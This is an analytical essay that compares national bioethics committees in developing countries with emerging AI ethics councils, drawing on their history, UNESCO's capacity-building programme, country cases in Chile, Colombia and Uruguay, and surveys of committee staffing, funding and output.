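# What National Bioethics Committees in Developing Countries Reveal About AI Ethics Bodies

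## What are national bioethics committees, and why compare them with AI ethics councils?

A national bioethics committee is a permanent body that advises a country's government and public on ethical questions in medicine and the life sciences, such as who should get a scarce vaccine first. The model developed in the United States and France in the 1970s and 1980s. Since the 1990s, many low- and middle-income countries have founded committees, often with help from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In early 2018, Köhler, Reis and Saxena had 146 national committees to contact for *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (2020).

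Many of the same governments are now creating or planning national AI ethics councils to advise on or review the ethics of artificial intelligence. The most capable AI their citizens use comes from a handful of foreign companies, the frontier developers. Bioethics committees have some experience with a similar situation, since foreign drug companies have long run clinical trials in poorer countries. The committees' record is therefore relevant to the open question of whether a national council can affect AI that a company deploys from abroad.

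### Adviser, reviewer, regulator

An advisory committee writes opinions, which have no legal force by themselves. CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026), a joint opinion of France's national committees for bioethics and for digital ethics, recommends a ban on invasive brain devices outside medical use. A ban needs a law, so the committees asked the government to take up the subject when France next revises its bioethics legislation.

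A research ethics committee reviews individual studies on people and can approve or refuse them. It might refuse a vaccine trial because the control group would go without a vaccine that works. Where national law requires approval, the sponsor (the company or institution that initiates the trial and is responsible for it) then can't run the trial. Most of these committees are based in hospitals and universities, but some countries have a national one.

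A regulator is a public authority that can issue binding orders. A medicines agency, for example, can take a drug off the market, and Indonesia's communications ministry, which regulates online services, can block access to a website. A local researcher recounts in Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026) that the ministry blocked access to Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, after Wikimedia refused to register with it.

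The first two kinds often share a name, and sometimes members. Köhler and colleagues report that many low- and middle-income countries, short of people trained in bioethics, widened the mandate of an existing research ethics committee to include policy advice. They also found recognised national ethics committees that may only review studies. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene (2017), in *International Capacity-Building Initiatives for National Bioethics Committees*, describe a similar overlap in parts of the European Union. Committees in the older member states usually only advise, but Slovenia's reviews most of the country's biomedical research and Lithuania's reviews multi-site studies. Purists object to combining the roles, but Gefenas and Lukaseviciene see some merit in it for small countries with little money for bioethics, because reviewing studies gives a committee regular work and a firmer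 standing.

Readers can infer little about what a country's ethics committee can stop from the fact that it exists. The same is true of AI ethics councils, since the term may refer to an adviser or a reviewer. People also confuse these councils with the committees of ministers that coordinate national AI strategy.

### How the model took shape

In 1972 a whistleblower, Peter Buxtun, revealed that the US Public Health Service had for forty years observed poor Black men in Alabama with syphilis and left them untreated. Congress held hearings and passed the National Research Act, which President Nixon signed on 12 July 1974. As The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50* recounts, the Act created an eleven-member national commission to work out principles for research on people. It also required institutions that wanted federal money for such research to have an institutional review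 board, the American name for a research ethics committee. The same law thus set up an advisory body and required review bodies, which may be one reason people still confuse the two.

The commission's best-known product, the Belmont Report of 1978, rests on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In *What's the Use?*, Brian and Cook-Deegan (2017) rate this part of the commission's work highly because the government turned its reports into regulations that still govern American research. They are much more critical of its other assignment, a study of where new biomedical technology was heading, and call the 568-page report "barely coherent".

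Congress gave the next body, the President's Commission of 1980 to 1983, a wider brief and an unusual power. It could send a recommendation to any federal agency, which then had sixty days to publish it and invite comments, and 180 days from publication to announce, with reasons, whether it would comply. Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, thinks this power was weaker than it looked. Only Congress could punish an agency for not responding, and once the commission closed, nobody was left to press for an answer. A commission's "only true power", Capron writes, is persuasion. The United States kept creating temporary commissions, each with its own charter. The last one held its final meeting in August 2016.

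France chose a permanent body, the National Consultative Ethics Committee (CCNE), which dates from 23 February 1983. It has outlived many governments, with new members arriving as terms expire. The president, parliament, ministries and universities can all refer questions to it, and by 2017 it had issued more than 120 reports. According to CCNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024*, a 2011 law makes it responsible for organising public debates before every revision of the bioethics laws. The committee still only advises, but its work reaches lawmakers when they are about to make a decision.

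European committees had a regional conference to bring them together from 1992. Poorer countries had nothing comparable, and for them the main prompt came from UNESCO, whose General Conference adopted the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights by acclamation in October 2005. Article 19 calls on states to establish, promote and support "independent, multidisciplinary and pluralist ethics committees" at the appropriate level, with four functions:

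1. to assess the ethical, legal, scientific and social issues that research projects on human beings raise;
2. to advise on ethical problems in clinical settings;
3. to assess scientific and technological developments, make recommendations and contribute to guidelines;
4. to foster debate, education and public awareness of bioethics.

Research ethics committees do the first of these, and hospital committees do the second. A national bioethics committee in the strict sense does the third and fourth. Since Article 19 doesn't specify the level at which committees should be set up, a government can satisfy its wording with several bodies or with one that tries to do everything. The article also gives committees no power to forbid or punish. A declaration does not bind states as a treaty would, so any force a committee has must come from its own country's law.

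France's AI ethics body grew directly out of its national bioethics committee, the CCNE. In December 2019, at the prime minister's initiative, a pilot committee on digital ethics started work under the CCNE. It produced nine opinions, on subjects that included facial recognition, chatbots and generative AI. A decree of 23 May 2024 replaced it with a permanent committee, the CCNEN, and CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024) presents France as the first country to have one. The president joined in February 2025 and the other twenty members only that September, more than fifteen months after the decree. CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025) adds that they serve unpaid and that the bioethics committee handles the new body's administration and budget. The CCNEN can choose its own subjects or take them from public authorities,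 and in April 2026 it issued the opinion on brain devices. Like the CCNE, it deliberates and publishes opinions, and its influence depends on whether people with power read them.

### How foreign AI reaches a middle-income country

France is rich and has its own AI companies, but middle-income countries, those in the World Bank's lower-middle or upper-middle income groups, get most of their advanced AI from abroad. How the AI reaches a country determines whether its developer has any legal presence there.

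| Route | How it works | Local office or licence |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | A person opens a chatbot on a phone or in a browser | None, unless national law makes foreign online services register |
| Paid programming interface | A local firm sends its customers' questions to the developer's servers and shows the answers in its own product | None for the developer, with the same exception; the local firm needs whatever its own trade requires |
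| Feature inside a messaging platform | The platform's owner adds an assistant to an app people already have, as Meta did with WhatsApp | Nothing new as a rule; the platform may already have an office or a registration |
| Government contract | A ministry buys a service or agrees a joint project | A signed contract, and often a local partner or office |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone can copy the numbers that make up a trained model and run it on their own machines | None, and the developer may not know who its users are |

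The developer decides which countries the first two routes reach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* lists the places where the company offers its chatbot, including Algeria, Angola, Bangladesh and Bolivia, and warns that it may block or suspend accounts used elsewhere. OpenAI keeps a similar list for its programming interface. Companies also adjust their prices to reach these markets. Nairametrics' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go plan to 16 new Asian countries* (2025) notes that Google launched its own AI Plus plan in Indonesia in September 2025 and soon expanded it to more than forty countries.

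OpenAI makes deals with governments through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, whose first phase aims for ten projects with individual countries or regions. Business customers in some places can also ask the company to store their data locally, though OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* names only one middle-income country, India. OpenAI keeps the model and decides how it behaves even when some data is stored in India.

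A state can nonetheless impose duties on a developer that has no office there. Indonesia requires every online service, domestic or foreign, to register before it operates, which is about the closest thing to a licence that a consumer chatbot faces. In November 2025, its communications ministry sent warning letters to 25 unregistered providers and threatened to block access to their services (MLex, 2025). The list in VOI's *Komdigi Sends Letter to 25 Unregistered PSEs in Indonesia* includes OpenAI, for ChatGPT, which had therefore been operating in Indonesia without the required registration. The ministry sent another 25 notices in mid-2026, and three operators complied immediately, according to the news agency ANTARA. ANTARA also reports that Indonesia's tax authority has made OpenAI collect value-added tax on its sales to Indonesian users. Neither registration nor tax collection involves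 an ethical review of the model.

### Four steps from opinion to conduct

For a national body to change what a foreign company does, four things have to happen. The body must learn of the conduct in time and judge it independently. It must then act or, if it lacks the power, get someone who has it to act. Finally, the company must comply.

A recent trial in Guinea-Bissau shows how this process can come under strain. A Danish university sponsored it with US government money, so no drug company was involved, but the steps are the same. The Associated Press reported in January 2026 that the plan was to give only some newborns the hepatitis B vaccine at birth and to track deaths, illness and long-term development in both groups. Critics called this unethical because it would withhold a working vaccine from infants at significant risk.

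The first step went wrong inside the health ministry, where a small ethics committee knew of the study but did not tell the national public health institute, according to former health minister Magda Robalo, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'*. Accounts of the second step conflict, but in both, independent judgement was absent or in doubt. In CIDRAP News' *Danish university places hold on controversial hepatitis B vaccine study in Guinea-Bissau*, the Danish dean responsible said the local ethics committee had approved the study and mentioned possible conflicts of interest behind the approval. Guinea-Bissau's health minister said the six-person committee had never met to review the study.

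Publicity rescued the later steps. American health journalists broke the story in December, and the minister suspended the trial in January, the month it was due to start. The US health department had recently asserted that the trial was going ahead, as Health Policy Watch's *Suspended or cancelled* reported. The university put the study on hold and asked the World Health Organization's research ethics committee to look at the protocol. The suspension was to last until the reviewing committee had the technical resources to decide, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC-funded hep B vaccine study in Africa suspended pending review, officials say*. Other people did the work that the local committee had not done. Without the journalists, the trial would probably have begun on schedule, even with an ethics committee in place. But the outcry alone would not have protected any infants if the minister had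 preferred the funding or the university had gone ahead anyway.

Now suppose a foreign chatbot, answering in a local language, starts giving parents the wrong malaria drug dose for their children. No rule obliges the developer to tell the national AI ethics council, so the council may hear of it from a newspaper months later, or never. Even then, it has no access to the company's logs or test results, and may have to rely on the company's own account of how often the error occurs. If the council still reaches a firm view, it can write to the health ministry, which may be negotiating an AI contract with the same company. If a regulator issues an order, a company with no office or assets in the country can fix the fault, withdraw the service or ignore the order. If the process fails at any of these points, the chatbot goes on giving the wrong dose unless the regulator blocks the service as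 a last resort. Blocking also takes the service away from everyone who was using it safely. The researcher who described the Wikimedia case to Global Voices similarly objects that blocking websites can violate human rights by cutting the public off from information.

The developer might correct the error for reasons unrelated to the council, such as bad press or a lawsuit at home. That would help the children, but it would not be evidence that the council had any influence.

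### Grounds for the comparison

National bioethics committees and AI ethics councils have much in common. They arise in the same countries, under governments with the same budgets and habits. UNESCO often sponsors both, having followed its bioethics declaration with a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Both also deal with foreign firms that know far more than they do. A drug company holds the trial data and employs the specialists who can interpret them, and an AI developer knows how it trained and tested its model. Köhler and colleagues have already grouped AI with gene editing as highly complex, fast-developing technologies that call for a cross-border response.

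Clinical trials and chatbots also differ, most obviously because a trial needs hospitals and patients in the host country. But bioethics committees are old enough to have a record to study, while most AI councils are not. According to Gefenas and Lukaseviciene, Côte d'Ivoire has had a bioethics committee since 2002, Kenya since 2008 and Ghana since 2009.

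## Why did developing countries create bioethics committees, and did the committees last?

Kenya, Ghana and at least a dozen other countries founded their committees with UNESCO's help. Even the first draft of UNESCO's 2005 bioethics declaration mentioned the need for such committees, according to *Assisting Countries in Establishing National Bioethics Committees* (2011). In 2006 UNESCO began a programme, Assisting Bioethics Committees, to help governments set them up.

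Governments also had their own reasons. Chile's parliament provided for a commission in a law that it passed mainly to ban human cloning and regulate research on people. In Colombia, international standing seems to have mattered. Universidad El Bosque's *Bios y Oikos* records a workshop on the planned council at which a former ambassador to UNESCO spoke about the commitment that came with joining UNESCO's intergovernmental bioethics committee.

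Many of the new committees struggled to keep going once UNESCO's trainers had left. Chile's never met at all.

### How UNESCO helped to set up a committee

UNESCO (2017) describes the procedure in an evaluation of its bioethics work:

1. A fact-finding mission looks at what the country already has: ethics committees, experts, university courses, laws and guidelines. UNESCO's readiness assessments for AI begin in a similar way.
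2. UNESCO's national commission, the country's own liaison body, brings the interested parties to a preparatory meeting, where they discuss what form the committee should take and agree a plan.
3. Once the government has officially established the committee, a memorandum of understanding makes the plan formal.
4. Three years of support follow. In the first year members learn working methods and the secretariat gets its own training. The second covers research ethics and policy advice, and pairs the committee with a more experienced one abroad. The third deals with specialised subjects chosen to suit local needs.

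Three international experts do the training as volunteers, and UNESCO pays their expenses. Most are current or former members of UNESCO's advisory bodies. In 2014–2016 they came from Mexico, Canada, Belgium and Austria, although the programme focused on Africa.

Gefenas and Lukaseviciene credit the programme with committees in eighteen countries: Côte d'Ivoire (2002); Guinea, Madagascar and Togo (2007); Gabon and Kenya (2008); Colombia, El Salvador, Ghana, Jamaica, Mali and Oman (2009); Malaysia (2010); Chad and Malawi (2011); the Dominican Republic and Ecuador (2014); and Comoros (2015).

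The dates need careful reading. Côte d'Ivoire's committee is four years older than the programme, and Colombia's had no members until 2019. UNESCO's evaluators, relying on a UNESCO brochure, wrote that nineteen new committees appeared in 2015, eleven of them in Africa. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene list only Comoros for that year. Eleven of the eighteen countries on their full list are African, so the brochure's figure was almost certainly a running total. The evaluators admitted that they had trouble counting the committees.

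UNESCO had little money for this work. It spent $1.33 million on bioethics activities worldwide in 2010–2011, but after its 2011 financial crisis that fell to $275,000 for 2012–2013. For 2016–2017 it planned to spend $1.69 million on activities and $3.9 million on staff, but by then bioethics shared the budget with the ethics of science and technology. The same money also had to cover courses for ethics teachers and meetings of three international advisory bodies, so the national committees can have received only part of it. The evaluation gives no separate figure for them.

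The programme was also short of staff. Six people ran it from Paris and twelve covered it in field offices. Only one of those twelve, in Montevideo, worked on bioethics full-time, and most of the others weren't bioethicists.

### What the evaluations found

UNESCO's Internal Oversight Service ran evaluations in 2010 and 2017. The 2010 evaluation covered only bioethics, which received three quarters of the combined budget for bioethics and the ethics of science. UNESCO responded with training for journalists, a network of young bioethicists, more teacher courses and more national committees. It did not revisit the design of the committees programme, which the 2017 evaluators said had not been reviewed since 2006.

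The oversight office hired an outside consultant, Jups Kluyskens, for the 2017 evaluation. She read UNESCO's documents, interviewed 27 people and surveyed four groups. Thirteen of fifteen UNESCO staff replied, but only 84 of 395 partners and member states did. Of 320 people who had taken UNESCO's training, 76 replied, and that group included both committee members and ethics teachers. The interviewees were UNESCO staff, members of its advisory bodies, holders of its university chairs, people from partner organisations and independent experts, so they were unlikely to include anyone whose committee had stopped meeting years earlier.

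UNESCO's evaluators found a "mixed picture" even in this fairly friendly sample. Members were replaced so quickly that three years was too long for a training programme. By the end, the committees had lost their early momentum and many of the people who had been trained. They still wanted help with new technologies and with preparing legislation, but UNESCO rarely returned after the third year, mostly for lack of money. The exception was Latin America, where the Montevideo specialist worked.

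The evaluators also found no proper way for committees to tell UNESCO what they needed. Some interviewees suspected the experts were choosing the topics. Few trainers came from Africa, and the guidance material needed more adapting to local conditions.

Countries also had to decide which ministry would host the committee. Several might lobby for it, and in some countries the dispute strained relations among the members. UNESCO preferred a ministry with broad responsibilities, such as education, while the World Health Organization favoured the health ministry. Some countries resolved the dispute by giving each interested ministry a seat on the committee.

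UNESCO's managers accepted most of the criticism but repeatedly said they had no money to act on it. For example, when the evaluators asked for a "theory of change", a written account of how the training was supposed to lead to results, the managers replied that they would need to hire a consultant and couldn't afford one.

An organisation has little reason to exaggerate its own failures, so the findings on turnover and follow-up are probably sound. The evaluators' view that the programme remained "relevant" deserves less weight. Outside research offers only a partial check. Langlois's *Contextualizing bioethics* covers Kenya and South Africa and draws on fieldwork with policy-makers, geneticists, ethicists, civil society and industry, a wider group than UNESCO's. But it studies how countries negotiated UNESCO's declarations and put them into practice, which is a broader subject than whether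 committees survived, and only Kenya is among the eighteen.

### Committees that existed only in law

Chilean law has provided for a national bioethics commission since September 2006, but none has ever been set up. Under Article 15 of Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Ley 20120* (2006), the president appoints nine experts in bioethics for four-year terms, with the agreement of two thirds of all serving senators at a special session. The commission would advise every branch of the state on ethical questions in biomedicine. It would decide by simple majority and record minority views.

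No president has set up Chile's National Bioethics Commission. Canales (2026), in *20 años sin Comisión Nacional de Bioética*, lists the governments that have not done so: two under Michelle Bachelet, two under Sebastián Piñera, Gabriel Boric's and, so far, José Antonio Kast's. The commission still did not exist on 2 December 2026, when El Mostrador published a letter to the editor about its absence, *La Comisión Nacional de Bioética* (2026). One of the letter's two signatories, Manuel J. Santos, had earlier co-written an article that called the commission a pending task.

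Parliament meanwhile kept legislating without the commission. In 2021 one chamber approved a bill on euthanasia and another on "neurorights", the protection of people's brain activity and data. That December, sixteen members of the convention drafting a new constitution proposed writing a national bioethics council into it. In *Iniciativa Convencional Constituyente N° 87-7*, Vidal, Loncon and colleagues (2021) wanted the council to cover much more than medicine, and mentioned AI policy and the regulation of platforms such as Google and Facebook as matters for bioethics. They blamed the commission's absence on successive governments' lack of political will. Voters rejected the draft constitution in September 2022.

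Colombia's council took longer to set up, but its history is more encouraging. Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1374 de 2010* (2010) created a council of at least fifteen people from civil society to advise the government. The president chooses each member from a shortlist of three. The government did not issue rules for drawing up the shortlists until March 2017, and the first members joined in October 2019, almost ten years after the law.

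After that, the council met more often than Congreso de Colombia required, which was at least every two months. According to Presidencia de la República de Colombia's *Decreto 081 de 2022* (2022), it held its 25th ordinary session in November 2021, an average of about one a month, even during the pandemic. A third of the first members had two-year terms so that the membership would turn over in stages. Four of them asked to stay, and the president reappointed all four in January 2022.

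Their new terms ran out in January 2026, and those of most other founding members should have ended in October 2023. It is unclear whether any president has appointed replacements. A draft decree from the Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación (2024) still lists the council among the country's national science bodies, but that doesn't show that the council still meets. Colombia in 2026 may well be back where it was before 2019, with a valid law but no working council.

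Uruguay is at an earlier stage. Its parliament created a national commission in December 2024, but the government did not name its representative on the panel that will assess candidates until nineteen months later (Presidencia de Uruguay, 2026).

| Country | Founding law | How members are chosen | First members | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | September 2006 | President, with two thirds of the Senate | None | Never set up |
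| Colombia | January 2010 | President, from shortlists of three | October 2019 | Exists in law; last known terms ended in January |
| Uruguay | December 2024 | Through an eight-member panel from parliament, government, the courts, universities and the academy of sciences | None by July 2026 | Selection panel still forming |

UNESCO had worked in both Colombia and Uruguay long before. A biographical note published by Universidad El Bosque (2018) mentions missions to train national bioethics commissions in Colombia in 2009 and in Uruguay in 2013. The trainees presumably belonged to earlier bodies, such as Colombia's intersectoral bioethics committee. UNESCO's evaluators heard that the programme had been most successful in Latin America, and they credited the full-time specialist in Montevideo. Montevideo is Uruguay's capital, so nearby expert help is not enough by itself to produce a committee.

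### What a founding statute is worth

Colombia is the best argument for having a statute. The 2010 law went unused for nine years but remained in force through two changes of president. When a government decided to act, the law had already settled the number of seats, the length of terms and who would nominate members. Members with fixed terms are also harder to dismiss after an unwelcome opinion.

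Chile's statute has done little more than give critics an unfulfilled legal duty to point to. It may even have made a commission harder to create. Any president who wants one must find nine people whom two thirds of the Senate will accept, though subjects such as euthanasia divide the parties sharply. Presidents lose no votes by doing nothing. In *La Comisión Nacional de Bioética de Chile*, Ramos, Arenas and Santos compare Chile with Mexico and Italy, whose commissions were created by executive decree in 2005 and 1990 respectively. A decree needs no supermajority, but a later government can cancel it just as easily.

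A strict appointment rule protects a committee from being packed with the president's friends. Chile's law includes such a rule, but the committee it applies to does not exist.

### Imitation, poverty or lack of demand?

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms fail in developing countries, have a theory called isomorphic mimicry that seems to fit such cases well. The term comes from biology, where predators avoid some harmless snakes whose coloured bands match those of venomous ones. A state can similarly benefit from having laws, offices and titles that foreigners associate with good government. Outsiders can easily check whether a country has an ethics committee, but finding out whether it does anything useful takes much longer, so a government gets most of the credit as soon as it founds one.

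Gefenas and Lukaseviciene share this worry, though they don't use the term. They ask what incentives poorer countries really had to found committees, and warn against bodies set up "merely to comply formally" with the recommendation to have one. When they looked for the committees' web pages, they often found no current information on members, mandate or opinions, and sometimes no page at all.

UNESCO's measures of success would have encouraged imitation. Its indicators for national committees counted bodies set up and countries supported, with a target of two countries for 2012–2013. They did not count opinions issued or advice followed, so a committee that soon dissolved could still have helped UNESCO reach its target.

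The rival explanation is that governments wanted working committees but couldn't pay for them. UNESCO's evaluators lean toward this explanation. They say committees are costly to run and report that many of the people they consulted were worried about resources. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene think poverty explains at least part of the missing information. They also point to politics, because open debate on bioethics is difficult under an authoritarian government or where one religion dominates.

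Lack of money doesn't explain Chile's case well. The World Bank has classed Chile as a high-income country since 2013, and nine experts with a small secretariat would hardly strain its budget. Vidal and colleagues wrote that the country had the people and the technical capacity. Money was not obviously what held Colombia up for seven years either, since what it lacked was a set of selection rules. Guinea, much poorer than either country, founded its committee in 2007, and UNESCO was still reporting on its active members in 2014–2016. Guinea's committee therefore had members, unlike Chile's, though this doesn't show how good the committee was.

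Imitation doesn't explain the committees well either. Chile left its nine seats empty, whereas a government that wanted to impress foreigners would have filled them and sent the members to international summits. Colombia's council, once it had members, met twice as often as the law required, which a body meant for show would have had little reason to do.

A third explanation, that nobody with power needed the committees, fits these cases better. Chile's national research agency requires ethics committees to evaluate all research on people, and researchers who want its money cannot skip them. Those committees operate with the same national budget and pool of experts that the advisory commission would draw on. But ministers and senators can pass a law on euthanasia without consulting the commission. There was little public pressure to change this. The University of Chile thesis *Comisión Nacional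 de Bioética de Chile* (2018) says that the commission had not attracted the public interest it deserved.

Committees that lasted tend to have had a required role in other people's decisions. Brazil's national research ethics commission, whose approval many foreign sponsors had to obtain, operated for decades. France's CCNE can't stop anything, but it has a guaranteed role in every revision of the bioethics laws. France's wealth helps, but Chile could also afford a commission, and its law never requires the government to use one.

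Three countries are too few to settle the matter, and all three are in South America, while most of UNESCO's committees are in Africa. Existing government records would be better evidence. If a committee asked for a budget and the finance ministry refused, that would point to poverty. If no one ever asked for one, or if the ministry left the post of secretary empty while filling others, imitation or indifference is more likely. The number of questions that ministers sent to the committee would be especially useful, because asking costs almost nothing, so a poor government that wanted advice would keep asking even if the answers came late.

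UNESCO's budget cut of 2012–2013 is also a rough natural experiment. Guinea, Madagascar, Togo, Gabon and Kenya founded committees early enough to finish their three years of training before the cut. Malaysia, Chad and Malawi founded theirs in 2010 and 2011, so the cut came partway through their training. If lack of money was the main problem, the first group should have met more often and published more than the second afterward, after allowing for differences in national wealth. If both groups did equally badly, more money for training would probably not have kept the committees going.

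## How are the committees staffed and funded, and does their advice reach policy?

Most national bioethics committees that have answered surveys are small, short of staff and dependent on government money. Whether governments act on their advice is much less clear, because few researchers have traced whether a committee's recommendations became law.

### What 87 committees reported in 2018

Köhler and colleagues ran the broadest survey of these committees on behalf of the World Health Organization (WHO), which also provides the secretariat for the committees' global summits. They emailed representatives of 146 committees and asked them to fill in an online questionnaire in English between 30 January and 21 February 2018. Eighty-seven committees (60%) took part. They came from 84 countries, of which 16 were low-income, 41 middle-income and 27 high-income.

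| What the committees reported | Median | Middle half of committees |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 15 | 12 to 20 |
| Meetings a year | 8 | 3.75 to 12 |
| Staff, in full-time posts | 2 | 1 to 3.5 |
| Staff needed, in full-time posts | 4 | 2 to 5.5 |
| Opinions, reports and recommendations | 2 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| Contributions to health laws and regulations | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Contributions to health policies | 1 | 0 to 3 |
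| Press releases a year | 0 | 0 to 2 |

Only 12 of 77 committees thought they had enough staff. Almost any office would ask for more people, but two posts are few for a body that must arrange meetings, answer enquiries and draft opinions on technical subjects such as gene editing. In 15 of the 79 committees with a secretariat, the staff received no pay for the work, perhaps because a ministry already employed them.

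Government was the largest source of money for 45 committees, and the median committee got 90% of its funds from government. Of the 74 that named their sources, 26 charged fees for reviewing research proposals, eight received money from international organisations and one received money from industry.

The fees show that many of these bodies reviewed research at least part of the time, since a committee that only advises has nothing to charge researchers for. Review committees have to meet often to keep up with applications, so a committee that met eight times a year may not have discussed national policy at every meeting.

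Many committees had little public reach. Thirty-one of the 87 neither issued press releases nor worked with broadcasters. Forty-five said that less than a quarter of the bioethics topics they dealt with in 2017 had made the news, and only six said that three quarters or more had.

The published tables don't split any of this by income group, so the medians combine countries as different as Germany and Guinea. At most 30 of the respondents were in high-income countries (27 countries, plus three extra committees from countries that sent more than one reply). Sixty-five committees were short of staff, so even if all 30 high-income committees were among them, at least 35 were in low- and middle-income countries.

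### How many committees gave no advice?

Of the 87 committees that replied, 21 (24%) made no ethics recommendation to their government in 2017. Another 59 didn't reply, so the share for all 146 is unknown. It could be anywhere from 14%, if all 59 made recommendations that year, to 55%, if none did.

The true figure is probably above 24%, because a committee that has stopped meeting is unlikely to have anyone to answer WHO's emails. But a questionnaire in English with a three-week deadline may also have put off some busy committees in French- or Spanish-speaking countries.

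The 21 committees that gave no advice may also be concentrated in poorer countries. If all of them were, they would make up as much as 37% of the committees there. Some had no duty to advise because they only review studies, but a health minister in such a country still gets no ethical advice from the committee.

### Two surveys of African committees

WHO's African office began asking about national committees after health ministers complained in 2001 that some studies in the region had no ethics review. For *Status of national research bioethics committees in the WHO African region*, Kirigia, Wambebe and Baba-Moussa (2005) sent a questionnaire to all 46 member states in 2003. Twenty-eight replied, and 18 of those had a national committee. Most of the other ten improvised, mainly by having health ministry officials pick a few colleagues to review each proposal.

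Ten of 17 committees were supposed to meet every month, but only seven of the 16 that reported how often they met in the previous year had done so, and one had never met. Kirigia and colleagues regretted not asking why, since the cause might have been a lack of money, members or proposals to review.

Among the 28 countries studied, those with a committee differed significantly from those without only in population, not in income per head, literacy, school enrolment or death rates. A sample this small could easily have missed a real difference, but the results don't support the idea that the poorest countries are the ones without committees.

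By 2012, having a committee had become normal. That year, Motari, Ota and Kirigia repeated the exercise for *Readiness of ethics review systems for a changing public health landscape* (2015), writing to 41 countries and leaving out the five Portuguese-speaking ones. Of the 33 countries that replied, 31 had a national committee according to the paper's country-by-country table (the abstract says 30), and 18 of those committees were set up after 2000.

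The new committees had similar gaps in funding, training and expertise. Twenty-five had secretarial support, but half wanted money set aside for their work. About two thirds asked for regular training in international guidelines, and just over half asked for training in how to evaluate clinical trials. Only about a third had an ethicist among their members, while more than half had a religious leader. About two thirds could penalize researchers who broke the rules, and all of those could suspend a study.

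Senior health ministry officials filled in this questionnaire, and two thirds of them sat on the committee they described. Motari and colleagues also take the committees' age as evidence that they have matured, but this evidence is weak.

Chad shows how little a committee's founding date may mean. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene list a bioethics committee established there in 2011 through UNESCO's programme. A year later, officials in Chad told Motari and colleagues that the country had no national ethics committee. Perhaps the officials didn't count a body that gave advice instead of reviewing research, or the committee existed only on paper.

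By contrast, the officials dated Ghana's and Mali's committees to 2002, seven years before the ones on UNESCO's list, so they were very likely describing older research ethics committees. Nigerian officials dated theirs to 1980, yet Princewill, Jegede and colleagues were still discussing the groundwork for a Nigerian bioethics committee in *Content development footprints for the establishment of a National Bioethics Committee* (2021). The African surveys are therefore weak evidence about who advises ministers, though they are good evidence about who reviews research.

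### What the committees have published

In *Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide*, Hummel, Adam and colleagues (2021) counted committees' documents instead of surveying the committees. They started from a WHO database and searched committee websites for documents that took a position on a bioethical question, up to November 2019. They found 124 committees in 100 countries and 1,108 documents, the oldest from 1975.

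The documents came from only 40 countries. The 58 committees in high-income countries wrote 970 of them (88%), an average of nearly 17 each, while the other 66 committees wrote 138, about two each. WHO's African Region, with 15% of the committees, accounted for 14 documents.

That ratio exaggerates the gap. Hummel and colleagues included reports from American commissions that closed long ago, but their count of committees included only those active in 2010 or later. Committees in rich countries are also older on average. The search covered only English, French and Spanish, so it would miss an opinion published only in Portuguese, Arabic or Indonesian, and it could not find anything from committees whose websites had lapsed. Length also varies, since German and British committees tend to write long reports, while French and Belgian ones tend to write many short opinions.

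Ten of the 13 committees in low-income countries concentrated on research, so counting published opinions can understate their work. A committee that examines fifty vaccine trials a year and publishes no opinions would count as unproductive, though it may protect more people than one that publishes many reports.

The most common subjects, both overall and in every income group, were research ethics, genetics, organ transplantation, assisted reproduction and the end of life. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene argue that in some poorer countries, corruption and scarce resources overshadow questions about new technology, and that committees there should set their agendas accordingly. The similarity across income groups suggests that many committees had borrowed an agenda from abroad, though 138 documents are limited evidence for this.

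### Which weaknesses are peculiar to poorer countries?

Ethics councils in rich countries complain of many of the same problems. Koporc, Sikorska and Puljak (2026) surveyed 26 councils in 23 EU countries between March and November 2024 for *Roles and functioning of the European Union National Ethics Councils*. Five had no money of their own, and two of those also had no help in kind, such as an office or a secretary. Only 13 of the 43 members and staff who gave personal opinions thought their council had enough money to do its job.

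| | Worldwide, 2018 (Köhler and colleagues) | African Region, 2012 (Motari and colleagues) | European Union, 2024 (Koporc and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Median of 2 full-time posts | 25 of 31 had secretarial support | Mean of 4 full-time posts, from 0 to 15 |
| Money | 90% from government at the median | Half wanted funds set aside for them | 5 of 26 had none |
| Ethical expertise | 72 of 87 had a philosopher or bioethicist | About a third had an ethicist | 40 of 43 respondents thought members had the expertise needed |
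| No advice or opinions | 21 of 87, in one year | Not asked | 1 of 26, in five years |

The columns don't match exactly. The mean can be four posts even if many councils have only one or two, and a council that publishes nothing in one year could easily publish something within five. The European sample also came from councils that had taken part in the European Commission's meetings, so it was unlikely to include dormant ones.

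Despite their money troubles, all but one of the European councils had produced opinions in the past five years, and most met at least once a month. Köhler and colleagues attribute the struggles of committees worldwide largely to a lack of funds, but the European results suggest that money is only part of the explanation. A council with unpaid members and a borrowed meeting room can still write an opinion if it has trained people and someone who wants to read it.

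Poorer regions seem to differ most from richer ones in trained people and basic rules. The evidence from outside Africa comes from *Capacity mapping of national ethics committees in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* (Abou-Zeid, Afzal and Silverman, 2009). Thirteen of the 15 committees in its table still needed to develop suitable national guidelines, ten lacked members trained in medical ethics, and nine couldn't properly monitor studies they had approved. The region includes some rich Gulf states, so poverty can't be the whole explanation there either.

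Missing public information does not always indicate poverty. Gefenas and Lukaseviciene found that committees in the countries that joined the EU after 2004 also told the public little about their work, and some had no website. By 2024, 25 of the 26 councils that answered Koporc and colleagues had a website. Websites are cheap, so committees in middle-income countries could probably close this gap faster than any other.

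Committees in rich and poor countries alike have trouble following up on their advice. Koporc and colleagues report that many European councils have no means of checking whether anyone carried out their recommendations, and that most have no formal role in making laws. One council said public authorities had consulted it only once in twenty years.

### Why publications are a poor measure of influence

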